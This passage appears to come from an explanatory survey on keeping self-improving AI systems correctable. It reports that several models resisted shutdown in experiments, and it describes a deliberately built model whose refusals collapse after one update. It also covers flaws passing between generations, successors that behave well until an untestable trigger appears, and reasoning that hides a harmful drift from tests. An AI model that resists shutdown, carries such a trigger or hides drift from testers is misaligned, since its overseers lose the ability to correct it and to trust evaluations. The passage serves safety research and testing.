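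The same paper argues that the problem may not be as hard as Thornley thinks. In 2024 he proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when its button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it tampered with the button. But a dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an AI that cares about people's wishes might carry on by default and stop on request, particularly if it takes the request as a warning of disaster. This is a good point about an AI that still cares about people's wishes, but the fourth condition of corrigibility matters most for an AI that has stopped caring during a series of rewrites.

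Evidence on whether language models accept shutdown is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models work through a list of maths problems and warned them partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions and a tendency to finish the task.

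### Letting each generation align the next

People may not be able to check a system far more capable than they are. They could instead align one that is slightly more capable, have it help align a slightly better one, and repeat the process. Each new system would then be only slightly more capable than the people or system checking it.

Small steps help because testers can more easily check a system that is not much more capable than they are. Finnveden and colleagues point out that testers at least as capable as the system can notice any clue that would reveal to it that it is being tested, and can recognise a harmful action when they see one. A much more capable successor might notice clues they had missed. If each successor is only slightly better, several testers with extra time may be able to check its decisions, although Finnveden and colleagues present this only as a hope.

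Suppose each of five AI testers has a 60% chance of noticing a given fault. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But the testers probably descend from the same model and share its blind spots. If one fault in twenty falls in a blind spot common to all of them, adding more testers cannot raise the share of faults caught above 95%. If each new generation of the system introduces one fault, the chance of catching every fault over twenty generations is at most 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

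The main objection to the method is that errors pass down. A system with a slightly wrong goal may train its successor towards the same goal and then approve the result. Hyperagents' successors inherited an insecure coding habit, which shows that a flaw can survive in this way. Researchers doing formal work on tiling haven't yet explained how an agent could recognise a more capable successor that shares its goal. A successor might also behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a famous large number that nobody has factorised, which it could check by multiplying them. Developers can reduce these risks by using unrelated models as testers and by keeping people involved in every generation, although people will find it harder to help as the systems improve.

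Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted, which suggests that AI can do some of the repair work. But if the true success rate were only 74%, ten successes out of ten would still happen about one time in twenty. Somebody had also already noticed the targeted failures, whereas the most dangerous faults across successive generations of AI systems may be ones nobody is looking for. Mitigating a failure also doesn't show that the repaired system has the right goal, or that it would work as honestly on its own successor.

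### A test before an update

Developers usually test a model by judging its answers. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test, however many questions it includes, can guarantee that a model will still behave well after its next update.

A tiny model with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. One version has weights of 1 and 1, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both multiply every input by 1, so no question can distinguish them. Now train each for one step to answer 2 when the input is 1, using the same standard procedure with a step size of 0.1:

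| | Weights before | Answer before | Weights after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Version B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

Large models have billions of weights, so they have vastly more ways to give the same answers now and different answers later. Bakman and colleagues prove that the amount of bad behaviour a model can hide this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

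Researchers deliberately trained a version of Llama with three billion weights to refuse harmful requests but comply after one further training step. Before that step, 95.4% of its answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, were safe. After one step on 32 ordinary examples of following instructions, only 8.5% were safe, while the normal version of Llama went from 97.5% to 97.3%. The effect depended partly on the training examples, since 92.3% of the altered model's answers were safe after a step on school maths problems.

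Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile. But the drift experiments show that harmless-looking updates can weaken refusals more gradually, so developers need to retest a system after each update and preferably also examine its internals.

### Measuring a change of disposition

Testers who repeat a test after every update need to know how large a change it can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) checks this by sampling the same model twice, since any difference must be noise. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. With these questions, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the right answer, and of about 6.5 to 11 points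 in less consistent models. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

Kaplan then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice. He varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful and compared each result with the same model trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training data | Change in good answers, reasoning on | Change in good answers, reasoning off |
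|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked the same as the one trained on none. But its answers with reasoning off and measurements of its internal activity both showed that its disposition had changed. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did. Operators often turn reasoning down to save money, so a model could pass its tests in one setting and then be used in another. Kaplan recommends testing models in both settings.

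A self-improving system can also change too gradually for testers to notice by comparing each version with the last. If its test score fell 2 points with every update, each comparison would usually miss the drop, but after fifteen updates the score would have fallen 30 points. Testers could detect this by comparing the current version with the original, if they had kept it.

Kaplan tested two small models and caused the drift deliberately. His questions also look like test questions, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could make any measurement of this kind unreliable. He found no sign that this had affected his results, but he couldn't rule it out.

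### When the improvement process changes

A system that revises its own method of improvement can undo the safeguards around it as well as its goal. Pu and colleagues conclude that developers must then reassess the evaluations and safeguards that govern later updates. What they need to check depends on what the new process can alter:

| What the new process can alter | What to check again |
|---|---|
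| The standards for judging improvement | Whether a higher score still means better work |
| The choice of experience or rewards | Whether the system still keeps within its limits |
| Rules for validation, access or keeping data | Whether security and privacy protections still work |
| Procedures for auditing or undoing changes | Whether people can still trace a change and reverse it |

The last row matters most for correction, since a system could keep its goal and behave well while making later mistakes impossible to undo.

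Pu and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new improvement processes. Developers would start two copies from the same version, continue one with the old process and the other with the new, and give them equal budgets. Outside tests that neither copy could alter would measure ability, safety and whether people could still intervene. The survey found that studies of revised improvement processes have looked mostly at gains in ability, and much less at whether limits and human control survive. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.
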